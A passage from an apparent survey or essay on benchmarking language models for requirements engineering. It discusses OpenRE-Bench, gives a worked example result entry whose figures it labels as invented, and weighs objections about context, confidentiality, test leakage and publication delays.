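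*OpenRE-Bench* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for systems in which several agents work on requirements together. Each system connects through a small adapter and is tested on the same cases, with the same settings and measures. The first version has ten cases. Five are hand-built, and five come from feature requests on GitHub, where the researchers began with 3,000 issues, filtered them to 1,396 and used 18. They also tried an optional filter that kept only issues with typical requirements wording. They then checked a sample of 30 issues that the filter had dropped, which few dataset creators do, and switched it off because 90% of the sample were real requirements.

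The results show why a shared procedure isn't enough. Three systems each processed the five GitHub cases three times. QUARE scored 4.82 out of 5 for verifiability, while the other two scored about 3.0. But the program calculates this score from the structure of the output, and much of that structure comes from the adapters. The number of elements in the final models, for example, was almost entirely fixed before the language model did anything. The researchers also developed QUARE themselves and rebuilt the other two systems from published descriptions. They rightly warn against reading the scores as a ranking.

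Interview tests such as ReqElicitGym cover another part of requirements engineering, but no published benchmark seems to test the same models on classification, tracing, specification writing and interviewing under one set of rules.

### A complete result for one task

Here is what a full entry might look like for one model on one classification task. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
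|---|---|
| Task | Does this requirement concern security? Yes or no, based on the sentence and the section around it |
| Data | 522 held-back requirements from ten projects, written after the model's training cutoff |
| Human labels | Four people per item, alpha 0.76; 22 ties scored separately, leaving 500 items, of which 100 concern security |
| Model | Model X, version of 14 September 2026, run on 20 November 2026 with default settings |
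| Prompt | One of five fixed prompts, chosen on the development data; one requirement at a time |
| Counts | 88 found, 12 missed, 40 false alarms |
| Scores | Precision 0.69, recall 0.88, F2 0.83 |
| Other prompts | F2 from 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Five runs | F2 from 0.82 to 0.84; same answer every time for 94% of items |
| Unreadable answers | 3, counted as "no" |
| Baselines (F2) | Flag everything 0.56, keyword search 0.61, small trained classifier 0.80 |
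| Uncertainty | 95% interval for F2: 0.75 to 0.89; for the lead over the trained classifier: −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Clear and disputed cases | Found 74 of 80 security items on which all four people agreed, and 14 of 20 on which one disagreed |

The entry uses F2 because the imaginary organisers count a missed security requirement as heavily as four false alarms. A team that disagrees can calculate another score from the counts. The model is clearly better than a keyword search, but it may be no better than the small classifier. A company could reasonably choose the classifier if it has labelled requirements and the model if it doesn't. In six of the 12 misses, one of the four people also considered the requirement unrelated to security. The other six are more worrying because all four people saw the connection to security.

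The whole entry takes less space than many papers use to describe their prompts. The expensive part is obtaining four labels for each requirement.

### Objections

Requirements depend on their context, as with Alstom's assignment of requirements to teams, so a shared benchmark won't fit every company. Including the surrounding document helps with unclear sentences, but not when two companies would rightly give the same sentence different labels. Held-back data and new items don't solve this either. A company can still apply the benchmark's scoring, baselines and number of runs to a few hundred of its own requirements. Its result won't be directly comparable with the public one, but it will show whether the model's strengths carry over to the company's own work.

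Confidentiality is a practical obstacle because it keeps most industrial requirements out of public datasets. A private test set partly solves this, since a company can keep its requirements, run the models itself and publish only the counts. This works well with open models, but testing a commercial model still means sending the requirements to its provider. Outsiders also have to trust labels they can't inspect.

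Public tests leak into training data, and strong models eventually score so high that the test no longer separates them. Replacing old items with new ones addresses both problems, at least for a while. Cheng and colleagues can automatically collect GitHub issues from after a model's training cutoff and turn them into cases. Of their first five GitHub cases, two came from after the cutoff of the model they used and three from before it. Adding cases takes little work because they have no reference answers, but for classification or tracing, somebody has to label the new items.

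Creating a dataset takes considerable work. *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* (2026) mentions a project that spent 75% of its time on this step. *BenchMeUp* (2026) presents agents that build a benchmark from a written description and check each item by running it. This is promising for tasks like program repair, where a test either passes or fails. But running a program can't determine whether a sentence about backups is a functional requirement, so for many requirements tasks people will still have to check the items, which will limit how quickly benchmarks can be built.

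New items also make scores from different years hard to compare, because the new version may be easier. Running the same open baseline model on both versions solves much of this problem. If its saved weights score 0.70 on the old version and 0.76 on the new one, the new version is probably easier for models of that kind, and a similar rise in a newer model's score is not evidence of progress.

A benchmark may also encourage people to reduce everything to one number and pick the winner. Publishing a profile for each task, with no overall total, makes this harder. A profile can show that a model finds most security requirements but explains links badly, which an average would hide. Readers can still average the numbers themselves, and the table by Dąbrowski and colleagues shows how easily a "best model" column undoes a warning against rankings. A ranking with intervals is useful for a single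 well-defined task, since a team has to choose a model.

The last difficulty is speed. The newest of the five small models in Study I came out in mid-2024, but Mallya and colleagues formally published their results in March 2026, and the extended paper followed in August. A test that anyone can run on the day a model appears helps reduce such delays, which private data and task profiles do not address. The full set of 180 runs in *OpenRE-Bench* cost $10.96, so money is hardly the obstacle for tests with automatic scoring. Where people have to judge the output, as in Study II, each new model requires more hours of work, and results will keep arriving late unless researchers can show that an LLM judge agrees with people closely enough on that task.
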